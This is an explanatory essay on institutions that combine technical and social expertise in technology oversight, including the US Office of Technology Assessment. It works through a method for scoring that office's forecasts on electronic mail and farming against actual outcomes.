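# Which institutions have combined technical and social expertise in technology oversight, and what they foresaw

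## What bridging technical and social expertise means

Technology oversight means finding out how a technology affects a society and advising or deciding what to do about it. Legislatures, governments and companies have all set up bodies to do this. These bodies share the practical problem that the people who understand a technology are usually not the people who understand its users. Engineers can miss how people will use a system or how the public will react to it, and social researchers can misjudge what the system can do.

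Whirlpool, the appliance maker, made the engineers' mistake in the 1970s when it launched a household trash compactor without fully working out what it would mean for waste disposal. According to *Technology Assessment*, an overview from the International Association for Impact Assessment, media criticism and local bans followed, and Whirlpool withdrew the machine, which never fully recovered commercially after a relaunch. The same company did see permanent-press fabrics coming and adapted its washers and dryers in time. So Whirlpool anticipated a change in laundry, which its engineers knew, but not how the public would feel about garbage.

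American legislators of the early 1960s had the opposite problem. They knew voters, law and budgets but could not judge technical claims, so they could not tell whether they were believing too much or too little. "We have to take a great deal on faith," said George Miller, chairman of the House Committee on Science and Astronautics. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often relied on testimony from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) collects these remarks in a history of how Congress came to want its own advisers.

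Technical expertise is knowledge of how a technology works and what it can do. Social expertise is knowledge of how people, markets, law and institutions respond to a technology. It can come from research or experience, so an economist or a farmer may have it. Bridging means producing findings that neither technical nor social experts could have reached alone.

A finding meets that definition if it would not have been reached without both groups. A report with an engineering chapter and a social chapter fails this test if each chapter would have come out the same without the other, however distinguished the contributors are.

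A groundwater model from southwest Nebraska shows how technical and social expertise can be combined. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) describes how a local water management district and a county extension agent (an adviser who carries university research to farmers) have organised the model's construction since the 1970s. Farmers and water managers set the questions, such as what happens to groundwater depletion if the district caps pumping or if farmers switch from corn to wheat. Federal hydrogeologists supply the modelling, university researchers add the economics and agronomy, and district technicians collect readings from local wells. Without the hydrogeologists, the farmers would know that their wells were dropping but not what a cap would do about it. The modellers, in turn, might well have worked on questions that nobody in the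 district was asking if farmers and managers had not been involved.

Several districts in Texas had no such go-between. By the late 1990s their managers were ready to limit pumping but lacked the models to persuade anyone that limits would work. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (2000), by Guston, Clark and colleagues, describes David Cash's fieldwork on the aquifer, which covered nine counties in three states and included more than 80 interviews and a survey of 220 extension agents. The fieldwork is good evidence of how the advice reached people, but weaker evidence that the go-between made the difference, since Texas and Nebraska differ in many other ways.

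### Where technology assessment came from

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects on society, done to inform public decisions. Joseph Coates, an early practitioner, formally defined it in 1976, emphasising consequences that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed". In his example, people who stay home to watch television go to fewer clubs and see less of their neighbours, become isolated, rely too heavily on their spouses, and eventually divorce more often. Each link is plausible but would be hard to establish, which illustrates the field's central difficulty.

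The term "technology assessment" came from Congress. A House science subcommittee led by Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat, began hearings on technical advice in October 1963. On October 17, 1966, it published the first report to use the term, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Document of the Day* (2009). The report listed possible dangers of technology, including unemployment, toxic pesticides, radioactive waste, and invasions of liberty by electronic snooping and computer data banks. It concluded that Congress needed an "early warning" system for both good and bad results.

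The people developing a technology may not warn of its harms themselves. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the National Academy of Sciences committee behind a 1969 study for Daddario, argued in *The Assessment of Technology* (1970) that decision-makers analyse a technology for the benefit of themselves or the people they represent. They often have little incentive, responsibility or authority to consider harm to anyone else. For the same reason, they may pass up opportunities that would look attractive from a wider view. If Brooks is right, giving developers better information will not be enough, because part of the problem is their incentives.

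Larry Ruff, an economist at the University of California at San Diego, told the subcommittee that societies are too complex for any committee to work out the effects of technology, "even in the past". He wanted to make polluters pay a fee and leave the rest to the market, though this would also require some assessment, because somebody has to identify the pollutant first. Industry critics went further and spoke of "technology arrestment". Daddario replied that assessment was a source of information for Congress, not a form of regulation.

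The Technology Assessment Act of October 1972 created the Office of Technology Assessment, which served Congress until 1995. Kunkle argues that the concept of technology assessment arose from a wish to control technology's side effects, but that Congress passed the Act mainly because it wanted advice independent of the executive branch. Hahn and Chalk (1972), in *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, explained to members that an assessment covers all significant consequences for society, the environment and the economy, whether direct or indirect, immediate or delayed. They added that an assessment was not meant to look for harms alone, decide whether a technology should be used, or slow it down. The Act opened the office's advisory council to people eminent in the physical, biological or social sciences or in engineering, which allowed a mixture of technical and social expertise but did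 not require one.

At first the experts were mostly scientists. In the 1980s, after bitter public conflicts over nuclear power and genetic engineering, assessors in Europe began to involve citizens and affected groups, and since the 2000s the field has mixed the two approaches. *Assessing technological innovations* (Heyen, Friedewald and colleagues, 2022) gives this history, following the sociologist Alexander Bogner. The change widened social expertise to include the public's own knowledge as well as scholars' knowledge about the public.

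### Boundary organisations

A boundary organisation is a body that works between researchers and decision-makers and answers to both. The political scientist David Guston developed the idea from sociological research on how scientists draw the line between science and everything else. In this view, people negotiate where that line falls, and a good boundary organisation gives researchers and decision-makers a place to do so without either side taking over.

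Guston sets three criteria for a boundary organisation. First, it allows for products that each side can use for its own ends. A scientist, for example, can use a patent to establish priority, while a politician can use it to measure what research money has bought. Second, it involves people from both sides, along with professionals who mediate between them. Third, it is separately accountable to each side. This last criterion draws on principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) whose knowledge and effort it cannot fully observe. A boundary organisation has two principals and needs resources from both, so it would harm itself by betraying one to please the other.

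The Health Effects Institute shows how this works in practice. In the late 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency did not trust the car industry's research on exhaust fumes, and a new law had just required carmakers to prove their products were safe. The two sides agreed to fund an independent institute in equal shares, about $3 million each. They approve appointments to its board, which then runs the institute on its own. One committee selects the research, and a separate one reviews it and publishes its critique alongside the investigators' report. The National Academy of Sciences examined the institute in 1993 and found that its research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness.

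An institution can be a boundary organisation without bridging technical and social expertise. The institute connected researchers with a regulator and an industry, but its findings on carbon monoxide were health science, and it could presumably have reached most of them without any social researchers.

There is also reason to doubt that dual accountability offers much protection. Guston and colleagues presented the benefits of boundary organisations as a hypothesis and described their five case studies as a check on its plausibility, not a formal test. In Guston's account, answering to both science and politics keeps an organisation from being captured by either. A later critique from international relations, *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making*, argues that politics is more likely to capture science than science is to discipline politics.

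### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

The verdict on the Health Effects Institute (good science, too little of it relevant or on time) fits a framework that Cash and colleagues drew from studies of water management, climate forecasting, crop research and fisheries. They argue that advice needs to be salient, credible and legitimate. It is salient if it bears on a choice its audience faces and arrives in time to affect it. It is credible if the audience finds it scientifically plausible and technically adequate, and legitimate if the audience considers the process behind it fair and attentive to the interests and views of the people concerned.

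These qualities are all judged by an audience, so the same document can satisfy one group and not another. State officials may trust a peer-reviewed survey of an aquifer because the state's best geologists wrote it, while landowners dismiss it because the geologists do not know local conditions. Strength in one quality also does not make up for serious weakness in another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large international scientific review, addressed questions that interested its authors more than the governments it was for, and those governments largely ignored it. In its early years, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave priority to peer review and the vetting of participants, but members from developing countries asked why so few of their own scientists were involved.

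Designing such a body is hard because these qualities conflict. Inviting decision-makers to help set the questions makes the answers more relevant, but it can also make the science look political. Excluding them protects the science's reputation but makes the answers less relevant, and those left out may call the process unfair. The group's 2003 follow-up article found that most efforts to raise one quality weaken the others, as Erica Goldman relates in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026).

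*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) concludes that advice is more likely to be effective when institutions raise all three qualities together, and the earlier paper describes a case where this happened. A Pacific centre that forecasts the effects of El Niño, the periodic ocean warming that disrupts rainfall, worked with water managers and farmers on the islands. The managers and farmers told the forecasters what they needed to know, which made the forecasts relevant, and provided local rainfall and streamflow data, which made them more credible. One plausible reading is that participants reduce the credibility of advice when they bring only preferences and increase it when they bring knowledge. That would support bridging, but Cash and colleagues say they have found no formula for balancing the three qualities.

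### Collingridge's dilemma

Relevance depends on timing, which is also the best-known obstacle to overseeing technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still change its course but doesn't know enough about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, change is slow and expensive.

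*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the early half of the dilemma arises because a young technology is still changing, and its effects appear only as people deploy it, scale it up and build their routines around it. The late half arises because everything else has since adjusted to the technology. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, retell Collingridge's example from energy planning, which shows a problem with judging forecasts by whether they came true. Planners expect demand to grow, so they build large power stations to be safe. Consumers get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it, so the forecast looks sound and the planners build again.

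Collingridge still thought technology could be controlled. He advised societies to prefer technologies that tolerate mistakes, which meant using many small units instead of a few huge ones, keeping fixed costs low, and keeping several options open. This approach sacrifices economies of scale. He also distrusted reliance on a few experts, and cited the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set an erroneous limit for safe exposure. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge did not explain how to decide who counts as affected by a technology or how to give those people real influence.

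Two German studies that Heyen and colleagues describe give some idea of how hard it is in practice to foresee a technology's effects at an early stage. One looked back at the spread of cars in West Germany between 1953 and 1973, using the United States between the wars as a guide, and found that predictions by analogy can be very accurate. The researchers already knew the outcome, so this is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result. The other was a forward-looking study of solar energy, in which a large interdisciplinary team logged its own doubts for more than two years. Of the 137 entries, 47 concerned missing data, methods or knowledge, 45 concerned time and money, and only 20 concerned the limits of prediction as such. A bigger budget could therefore have reduced much of the uncertainty.

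Two entries in that log recorded disagreement within the team, at a time of open political dispute over renewable energy in Germany. A team can contain many disciplines and still share one outlook, so it matters whom an institution brings in and when.

### The designs

An assessment office is a standing body that assesses technologies for a legislature, and some European ones add panels of ordinary citizens. A public committee brings together scientists, lawyers and lay members to advise on a contested technology. A company can appoint an advisory board of outsiders or hire its own social researchers. Embedded staff work day to day in an organisation from another field, such as a social scientist in a laboratory or a technologist in a government department. Red teaming is a structured attempt to find harmful behaviour or uses of a system, before or after its release. AI developers can recruit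 experts for it from fields such as medicine, law or biology.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The term covers any such body, whatever its government currently calls it.

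## How to score an institution's foresight

One way to compare these designs is by how well each kind of institution foresaw what a technology would do. Most such judgments rest on anecdotes. Supporters and critics who disagree about whether an office's reports came true may both be telling the truth, because they remember different reports. A fair score requires the scorer to set the rules before looking up the outcomes.

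### A procedure

The first step is to choose the reports without knowing how they turned out. Any mechanical rule works, such as taking every report from a given five years or every tenth title in a catalogue, as long as the forecast dates have passed. A scorer who knows the outcomes will tend to pick the reports people still talk about, which are the spectacular hits and misses.

The next step is to copy out the claims word for word and write beside each one the statistic that will settle it. This is harder than it sounds, because a statistic's definition can change over time. For a forecast of postal jobs, the obvious source is the United States Postal Service's table *Number of Postal Employees Since 1926* (2026), which shows staff rising from 547,000 in 1983 to 673,000 in 1984. But the table counts full-time employees up to 1983 and career employees afterwards, so most of the increase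 probably comes from the change in definition.

The scorer then sorts the claims, because they need different tests. A forecast has a date and a measurable outcome, so the scorer can compare it with what happened. A conditional projection states what would follow if certain assumptions held. If they didn't hold, the scorer can judge only the choice of assumptions. A warning names a possible harm without a date or a probability, so the scorer checks whether the harm occurred, and in the way described. A report that only raises a question earns credit if the question turned out to matter. Institutions often blur these categories. If a body calls a projection "likely", or urges action because of it, the scorer can reasonably count it as a forecast.

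A forecast can be right about the direction of change and badly wrong about the date, so direction, size and timing need separate scores. A useful measure of accuracy on size is the share of the predicted change that took place. If a forecaster expects a figure to rise from 100 to 150 and it reaches 110, four-fifths of the predicted growth did not happen, even though the forecast may not look terrible.

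An institution's score should also depend on what a reader at the time could have known without the report. If several earlier studies had made the same claim, the institution deserves little credit for repeating it and perhaps less blame if it was wrong. The simplest comparison is between the report's forecast and a straight-line extension of the existing trend.

False alarms should count too, because a body that warns of everything will never miss a disaster, but nobody can learn much from its warnings. Assessing an institution's influence and the harm it prevented requires different evidence, so that comes after the scoring.

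Two reports by the Office of Technology Assessment show how the procedure works. They are useful for practice because they contain numbers with dates attached, but two reports chosen for that reason cannot show how often the Office's forecasts were right.

### The 1982 report on electronic mail

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Implications of Electronic Mail and Message Systems for the U.S. Postal Service* (1982) examined how much mail electronic messages and payments would replace. The advisory panel had an excellent mix of technical and social expertise. Its members included the network engineer Paul Baran, the sociologists Sherry Turkle and James Rule, and a former vice president of the postal workers' union.

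The Office's model started with the mail sent in 1977, divided by content, such as bills, letters and advertising, and by whether households or organisations sent and received it. For each segment, the analysts estimated the largest share that electronics could take, such as 90 percent of bills and financial statements. They then assumed that take-up would follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then levelling off. Electronic payments, for example, would reach 5 percent of their potential in 1985 and 75 percent in 2005. The analysts subtracted the lost mail from a total that would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year.

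They distinguished two kinds of electronic message. A sender transmitted a hybrid message by computer to a post office near the recipient, which printed and delivered it. A fully electronic message travelled by computer all the way, as e-mail does now. They expected the Postal Service to keep the hybrid business and lose the fully electronic messages.

From this work, the Office forecast that mail volume would probably peak within ten years and fall below the 1981 level of 110 billion pieces sometime in the 1990s. It also forecast that volume in 2000 would be between 70 and 110 billion pieces under any plausible scenario. The actual totals below come from USPS's *Pieces of Mail Handled, Number of Post Offices, Income, and Expenses* (2026).

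| Billions of pieces | 1985 | 1990 | 1995 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, 2 percent underlying growth | 115.7 | 118.2 | 106.2 | 88.5 |
| Case with 3 percent underlying growth | 125.2 | 134.2 | 126.6 | 110.8 |
| Actual | 140.1 | 166.3 | 180.7 | 207.9 |

The total for 2000 was nearly twice the top of the Office's range. Volume peaked at 213.1 billion in 2006, fourteen years after the latest date the Office had allowed. It was still 112.5 billion in 2024 and fell below the 1981 level only in 2025, at 108.7 billion. For the period the report covered, the forecast was wrong on direction, size and timing. Scoring the Office as right but early seems too generous to me, since a postmaster deciding how many people to hire in 1990 needed to know when volume would fall.

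Either of two assumptions could have caused the error: how fast people would take up electronic messages, or how fast the mail would have grown without them. A little arithmetic separates the two. With 2 percent growth and no electronic competition at all, the Office's model gives about 160 billion pieces in 2000, and the Office expected electronics to take about 72 billion of those away from the post. Call the number that electronics really took *D*. Without electronics, the mail would have reached 207.9 + *D* billion, so:

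- the error in underlying growth was 48 + *D* billion pieces
- the error in electronic take-up was 72 − *D* billion pieces

So both assumptions failed. Even if electronics had taken no mail, the assumption of slow growth would explain 40 percent of the forecast's error. If electronics took more than 12 billion pieces, that assumption was the larger source of error. Nobody can directly observe *D*, the number of pieces electronics took, but it was probably above 12 billion. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that business-to-business mailings had fallen by 10 billion in five years, even as total mail kept rising. Ordinary stamped letters per adult began to fall in 1996, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2017).

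The mail grew largely because of advertising. According to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Advertising Mail* (2016), bulk advertising mail grew by 9.8 percent a year between 1980 and 1988, almost three times as fast as the economy. Marketers had begun managing their mailing lists with computers, which let them target likelier customers and waste less postage. The Postal Service had also begun giving discounts to large mailers who sorted their own mail. Pearsall's *The Effects of Worksharing, Other Product Innovations and the 9/11-Anthrax Attack* uses a statistical model of postal demand to estimate that these discounts and other new products generated about 37 percent of all volume by the end of 2003, or roughly 75 billion pieces. The estimate depends on how well the model predicts what volume would have been without discounts, but even half of it would be a large effect.

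Computers were creating mail as well as replacing it. The Office of Technology Assessment considered whether new technology might stimulate extra messages, but only hybrid ones. To foresee the larger effect, it would have had to combine what databases could do with how advertisers would respond to cheaper postage. Bridging technical and social expertise is supposed to produce this sort of finding. The panel included people who could have contributed to it, but their presence was evidently not enough.

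There were also hints in the data. Mail had grown by 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1977 and by 4.2 percent a year from 1977 to 1981. The model was already wrong when the Office published, because it put the 1981 total at about 100 billion pieces when the real figure was about 110 billion. The analysts raised all their results by 10 percent to correct for this, but they didn't change the growth rate. They judged 4 percent growth unlikely over the long term, and 3 percent somewhat optimistic given the uncertain economy. Actual growth from 1981 to 2000 averaged 3.4 percent a year, after subtracting any mail lost to electronic communication.

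A scorer should check how a forecast was supposed to come true, because one of the report's numbers was almost exactly right for the wrong reason. The Office expected first-class mail (mostly letters, bills and payments) to shrink from about 61 percent of all mail in 1985 to 51 percent in 2000. The actual share in 2000 was 50 percent, with 103.5 billion first-class pieces, according to USPS. But the Office had expected first-class mail to fall to 45 billion pieces while everything else held fairly steady. Instead, both rose, and advertising rose faster. First-class mail did not peak until 2001, at 103.7 billion pieces.

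#### Printed electronic mail

The Office did better on the hybrid service. A consulting study by the electronics company RCA had predicted 25 billion printed electronic messages a year. The Office thought this too high and advised planning for 7 to 17 billion in twenty years' time. It also described a slow-growth scenario of only 40 million messages after five years.

The Postal Service opened its own version, E-COM, in January 1982 and closed it in September 1985. USPS's *E-COM, Electronic Computer Originated Mail* reports 3.2 million messages in the first year and 23 million in fiscal 1984. The Office was therefore right to doubt RCA. The Office's slow path was about the right order of magnitude at first, but even the bottom of its planning range was far too high.

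The Office's warnings about E-COM were better than its numbers. It pointed out that the 1978 cost estimates were out of date and that nobody knew whether the service would cover its costs. It also warned that, without clear direction from Congress, disputes among regulators could drag on until the opportunity had passed. Both concerns proved justified. FedTech (2013) cites a 1985 Cato Institute estimate that the service charged 26 cents a letter and lost $5.25 on each one. The regulator recommended roughly doubling the price, but the Postal Service's governors refused because they thought it would drive customers away.

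Ellis (2013), in *The Premature Death of Electronic Mail*, argues from the regulatory records that telecommunications companies and regulators reshaped E-COM in ways that ensured its failure. If so, the Office identified the right mechanism. E-COM may instead have lost so much money simply because few businesses wanted it, though the regulatory fight may itself have kept customers away.

#### Postal jobs

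The Office expected the Postal Service to need 20 to 25 percent fewer workers in 2000 than the 667,000 it had in 1980, or 500,000 to 534,000. In 2000 it had 787,538 career employees and 901,238 employees in all, according to USPS staff tables. The career figure is probably the closer match for the Office's 1980 number, and it is 18 percent higher. The Office also expected clerks and mail handlers to lose about two-fifths of their 303,560 jobs, but there were about 343,000 clerks and mail handlers in 2000.

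This error comes mostly from the first one. The Office assumed that productivity would improve by 1.5 percent a year, but pieces of mail per career worker rose by about 2.5 percent a year, which on its own would have meant even fewer jobs. Staff numbers went up because volume nearly doubled. When one forecast feeds another, a scorer who counts both misses at full weight exaggerates how often the institution was wrong.

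#### Who else was saying it

The forecast was not new in 1982. A federal commission had warned in 1977 that electronic diversion would be a major threat to the Postal Service's basic business, and Ellis notes a mid-1970s estimate that electronic payments would take about 23 percent of first-class mail by 1985. In February 1981 Congress's auditors at GAO published *Implications of Electronic Mail for the Postal Service's Work Force*, which averaged the results of earlier studies by consultants and academics. It projected that by 2000 the Postal Service would need 88,000 to 210,000 fewer workyears than the 673,000 it used in 1979. That is a cut of 13 to 31 percent, and the Office's 20 to 25 percent falls in the middle of that range.

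Even in a case where electronic communication didn't grow at all, GAO projected 88,000 fewer workyears, because it expected productivity to grow faster than mail volume. It cited the new discounts as a reason the Postal Service would need fewer sorters, but it doesn't seem to have accounted for the extra mail they could generate.

Agreement among these studies was weak evidence that they were right. They used one another's data and reflected the same worry, so they were not fully independent.

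### The 1986 report on farming

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology, Public Policy, and the Changing Structure of American Agriculture* (1986) covered 150 technologies that might reach farms by 2000, from gene transfer to electronic ear tags. It is a useful companion to the mail report because it combined technical projections of what a cow or an acre would produce with social projections of how many farms would survive and how much of the output the largest farms would control.

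| | 1982 | Projected for 2000 | Actual | Share of predicted change that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, bushels per acre | 113 | 139 | about 137 | 92 percent |
| Milk per cow, pounds | 12,300 | 24,700 | about 18,200 | 48 percent |
| Farms producing 75 percent of output | just over 300,000 | 50,000 | about 144,000 (2002) | about 60 percent |
| All farms, millions | 2.24 | 1.25 | 2.17 | 7 percent |

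The 1982 number of farms producing 75 percent of output is an estimate from the report's breakdown of cash receipts, in which the 302,000 largest farms received about 73 percent.

The farm numbers count as forecasts under the rule above because their table is titled "most likely projection". The text introduces them with "if present trends continue", which would otherwise make them a conditional projection.

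The corn forecast was very accurate, but harvests vary with the weather, so a single year's result may make a forecast look better or worse than it was. The milk forecast was right about the direction but predicted twice the actual gain. The Office correctly predicted that fewer farms would dominate production, but it greatly overestimated the extent of this change, and the total number of farms barely changed.

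So the worst miss was a social forecast, but the technical forecasts were not all better. The corn and milk forecasts differed in how much change the Office expected from new technology. For crops, it expected biotechnology to arrive late and assumed that yields would rise at about their historical rate. For milk, it expected new products to raise growth from 2.6 percent a year to 3.9 percent, especially a genetically engineered growth hormone that had increased milk output by 20 to 30 percent in trials. Extending the old trend to 2000 and adding the hormone's effect gives close to 24,700 pounds, as though nearly every herd in the country would adopt it.

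The Office also expected the Food and Drug Administration to approve the hormone within three years, but the agency did not approve it until November 1993, more than seven years after the forecast. Part of the error in this technical forecast may therefore have come from misjudging the regulator and farmers.

The report's own income figures may explain why more small farms survived than the Office projected. In 1982 the average small farm, with sales under $20,000, lost $615 on farming while its owners earned $20,505 elsewhere. The Office noted that many of these owners kept a farm for recreation or as a tax shelter. Such families did not depend on farm income, so losing money on farming did not force them to leave. The number of small farms had fallen by 39 percent since 1969, and the Office projected that the decline would continue, despite this reason to doubt it. This explanation is plausible,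 but the evidence here does not rule out others, such as changes in farm subsidies.

### What counts as a good score

A forecast that misses by 30 percent might be good or bad, depending on how hard the question was. The scorer needs a base rate, meaning the accuracy that comparable forecasts usually achieve. The fairest comparison is with forecasts of the same quantity made around the same time. By that standard the Office's mail report was ordinary, because the other studies predicted the same decline in postal work.

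Comparing forecasts with a simple extension of the past trend is a harsher test. Extending the 1947–77 growth rate from the 1981 total gives about 200 billion pieces of mail in 2000, within 4 percent of the actual total. That period is easier to pick in hindsight, but even the slower average rate for 1900–77 gives 160 billion, much closer than any of the nine projections the Office of Technology Assessment charted. For milk per cow, extending the old trend gives about 19,500 pounds, which is 7 percent too high, while the Office's figure was 36 percent too high. In both cases, a detailed model of a coming technological change did worse than assuming the trend would continue.

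Trends do break, and assessment offices exist partly to spot such breaks. Extending the past trend with a ruler would have predicted the number of farms badly, and a postal planner who did the same in 2006 would have been wrong for the next decade. The comparison with the ruler puts the burden of proof on a body that predicts a break. It should show why the old trend will end and why it will end by the stated date. The Office gave detailed reasons why the trend would end, but much weaker ones for the date.

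### Influence and prevented harm

A report's accuracy is little evidence that anyone listened to it. To claim influence, a scorer should be able to name a decision, show that the people who made it used the report, and explain why they would probably have decided otherwise without it. The farm study meets only the first of these conditions. The Office sent Congress an interim version in time for debates on the 1985 farm bill, but that does not show that the study changed the bill. The warning about E-COM may be more instructive, because it was among the most accurate parts of the mail report, and the service still closed three years later after the kind of regulatory dispute the Office had described.

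A warning is harder to score when the predicted harm never appears, because people may have prevented the harm by acting on the warning. Defenders of any institution can abuse this argument to excuse wrong predictions, so it requires that someone acted after the warning and that the action could have stopped the harm. There should also be some record linking the action to the warning. Evidence from a place that ignored a similar warning helps a great deal.

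The postal case is a fair test of these conditions. Discounts for large mailers could certainly have stopped a decline in volume, and by Pearsall's estimate they did more than anything the Office considered. But the Postal Service introduced the first of them in 1976, six years before the report. Fear of electronic competition may have encouraged it to extend them later, but Pearsall attributes their effect to efficiency, because large mailers could do some of the sorting more cheaply than the Postal Service. On this evidence, the forecast of a decline before 2000 was a false alarm. The decline after 2006 should be recorded separately as a late arrival, because if it erased the false alarm, any forecaster could score well by waiting long enough.

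Action can also distort the score by making a forecast come true, as with Collingridge's energy planners, whose forecasts of demand helped create that demand. A scorer should therefore ask what people did because of each forecast, whether it was a hit or a miss.

### Whether assessment should be judged by prediction at all

Many practitioners would object to scoring foresight at all. They would say that assessment exists to show legislators the range of choices and consequences, and that a report can do this well even if events take another course. The Office of Technology Assessment took this position on its mail study, stating that the study was not a prediction, that its models were very sensitive to their assumptions, and that precise-looking results could mislead. The Postmaster General had gone further in 1980, telling GAO that twenty-year projections in this area were "guesstimates".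 GAO agreed that the projections were uncertain but replied that the numbers still gave policymakers a useful framework.

This is partly right, but the disclaimer doesn't cover everything the Office wrote. It called the peak in mail volume likely, offered the decline as a reasonable basis for planning, and urged Congress to act "aggressively" because the chance to adapt would pass before the losses became visible. That advice depended on when the decline would start. If mail volume was going to double first, Congress and the Postal Service had far longer to prepare than the Office told them.

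The report also does poorly when judged by its stated purpose of widening the options. Its nine charted runs for 2000 range from 63 to 111 billion pieces of mail. The actual volume was 208 billion, nearly twice the highest of them. A legislator who studied every page would have learned many ways to manage a shrinking postal service, but would not have considered how to manage one that needed more staff. Checking whether the outcome fell within the range of the scenarios is a fair test for a body that refuses to predict.

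The objection is strongest for conditional projections, which can be sound even when the condition is met decades late. In 1980 first-class mail covered about 55 percent of the Postal Service's fixed costs, which would not shrink much with volume because carriers still have to visit every address. The Office correctly reasoned that a fall in first-class mail would force the Postal Service to raise prices, cut services or find large savings. First-class mail began to fall after 2001, later than the Office had expected, and by 2025 it was down to 42.2 billion pieces. Between 2007 and 2011, as Ellis recounts, total mail volume fell by about a fifth, the Postal Service lost $25.4 billion, and its managers considered closing more than 3,000 post offices. A new legal duty to fund long-term retirement obligations in advance accounted for much of the loss, but by Ellis's figures the Postal Service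 would have lost $10 billion between 2009 and 2011 even without it.

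## Running an assessment office inside a legislature

The Office of Technology Assessment, which produced the mail and farm studies, had about 200 people and worked only for Congress. Congress funded it from 1974 to 1995, and over that period it issued about 750 assessments, background papers and other publications. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995 ($33.4 million in 2019 prices), according to the Congressional Research Service's history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*. In one year in the early 1980s, more than 100 visitors from 25 countries came to see how it worked.

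The Office hired people from many fields. Of its 131 analysts at the end of 1992, 45 percent had their highest degree in natural science or engineering, 25 percent in social science, 8 percent in policy, and the rest in the humanities, business or other fields. These figures come from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Policy analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal review that is also the best evidence on the quality of the Office's work.

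### From request to release

A study usually started with conversations between the Office's staff and congressional aides. The staff heard topics from the aides and also suggested their own, and a committee that liked an idea would then formally request a study. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, quotes a Senate aide who called this "lobbying". It was also a sensible way to find out what Congress would need to know in two years.

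Only a committee chair, the Office's governing board or its director could start a full assessment. In practice, most requests came from a committee's chair and its senior minority member together. The staff checked that they had the people and money, that the Office could add something useful, and that interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan. They then wrote a proposal for the board.

The Technology Assessment Board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and its chairmanship alternated between the two chambers. Accounts differ on how closely its members examined proposals. Peter Blair, an assistant director of the Office of Technology Assessment, wrote in *The OTA Legacy*, the archive the Office left when it closed, that the board met about every six weeks with strong attendance. Warner counted about four meetings a year, averaging less than an hour, at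 which members usually approved the director's requests by acclamation. Blair was writing ten years after Warner, and the board may have become more active by then. Warner adds that short meetings could be enough because the Office's staff had usually settled disagreements with the members' aides beforehand.

After approval, the Office assigned a small team to the study and assembled an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people. The panel for the 1986 farm study included economists, a rural sociologist, farmers, an executive from the chemical company Monsanto, and a representative of an environmental group. Panels met two or three times. Early on they helped decide what the study should cover and whom the team should talk to, and later they criticised drafts. Meanwhile, outside contractors analysed data and wrote case studies, and the team held workshops on narrower questions.

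As many as 100 outsiders reviewed a draft. The director then sent the final version to the board, which had to authorise its release. By authorising it, members certified that the Office had consulted widely and followed its review process, but they did not have to agree with the report. Blair tells of a member who voted to release a study of the textile industry and the next day issued a press release attacking some of its options. This seems to be how the system was meant to work, because the member could defend his constituents without blocking the study, though some people thought it hypocritical.

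Blair put the usual length of a study at 18 to 24 months and its direct cost at about $500,000.

### Who controlled the text

The staff wrote the report, took responsibility for its conclusions, and did not ask the panel to agree. Blair explains that Congress probably wouldn't have asked for the study if a consensus had been available.

This allowed the Office to put people with a stake in the outcome on its panels. Monsanto, for example, was one of the companies developing the growth hormone behind the farm study's milk forecast. Its executive probably knew things about the hormone that few outsiders did, but also had a reason to promote it. If the panel had needed to sign the report, Monsanto and the environmental group could each have blocked anything that hurt them, and the result would probably have been vague. Because the staff were in charge, panel members could only argue for changes.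 The analysts could still believe an overly optimistic company, and the milk forecast turned out far too high, though nobody has shown that Monsanto was the reason.

People judge a claim partly by who makes it. During the fight over the supersonic transport, a proposed American airliner, opponents argued that its exhaust could cause skin cancer by disturbing the atmosphere's filter against radiation. Emilio Daddario, who became the Office's first director, recalled in 1972 that this charge lost much of its credibility because it came from environmental groups. The claim that foreign sales of the aircraft would help the balance of payments lost credibility too, because it came from enthusiasts in the administration, and Congress had no one it trusted to check either claim.

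The drawback was that a project team was free to reject reviewers' criticisms, even good ones. The director and the board received a memo with the main criticisms and the Office's responses, which made objections harder to ignore. But the memo didn't help when nobody had made a connection, such as the one between databases and advertising mail that the 1982 mail study missed.

The Office of Technology Assessment generally gave Congress a set of options, with the likely consequences of each, and left the choice to the members. Many of its staff believed that the law required this, but when the office's reviewers checked in 1993, they found no such rule in the Technology Assessment Act. Offering options was a habit that suited an office that answered to both parties. Granger Morgan, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, noted that legislators on opposite sides often cited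 the same report. But George Brown, a California Democrat on the board, doubted in 1984 that Congress needed a list of options, and wanted "clear strategic advice" instead.

### How the Office lost trust by 1977 and rebuilt it

The Office was much closer to its board in its early years. Most of the senators on the board had their own aides working in the Office, and many projects served the political needs of individual members. In 1977 Daddario announced that he was leaving, as he had long said he would. William Safire, a New York Times columnist who had written speeches for Richard Nixon, claimed that Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's chairman, had forced Daddario out and planned to replace him with a Kennedy aide. Safire's source was Marjorie Holt, a Maryland Republican and the board's vice-chair. She resigned within a week of Daddario, complaining that Kennedy and his allies dominated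 the board.

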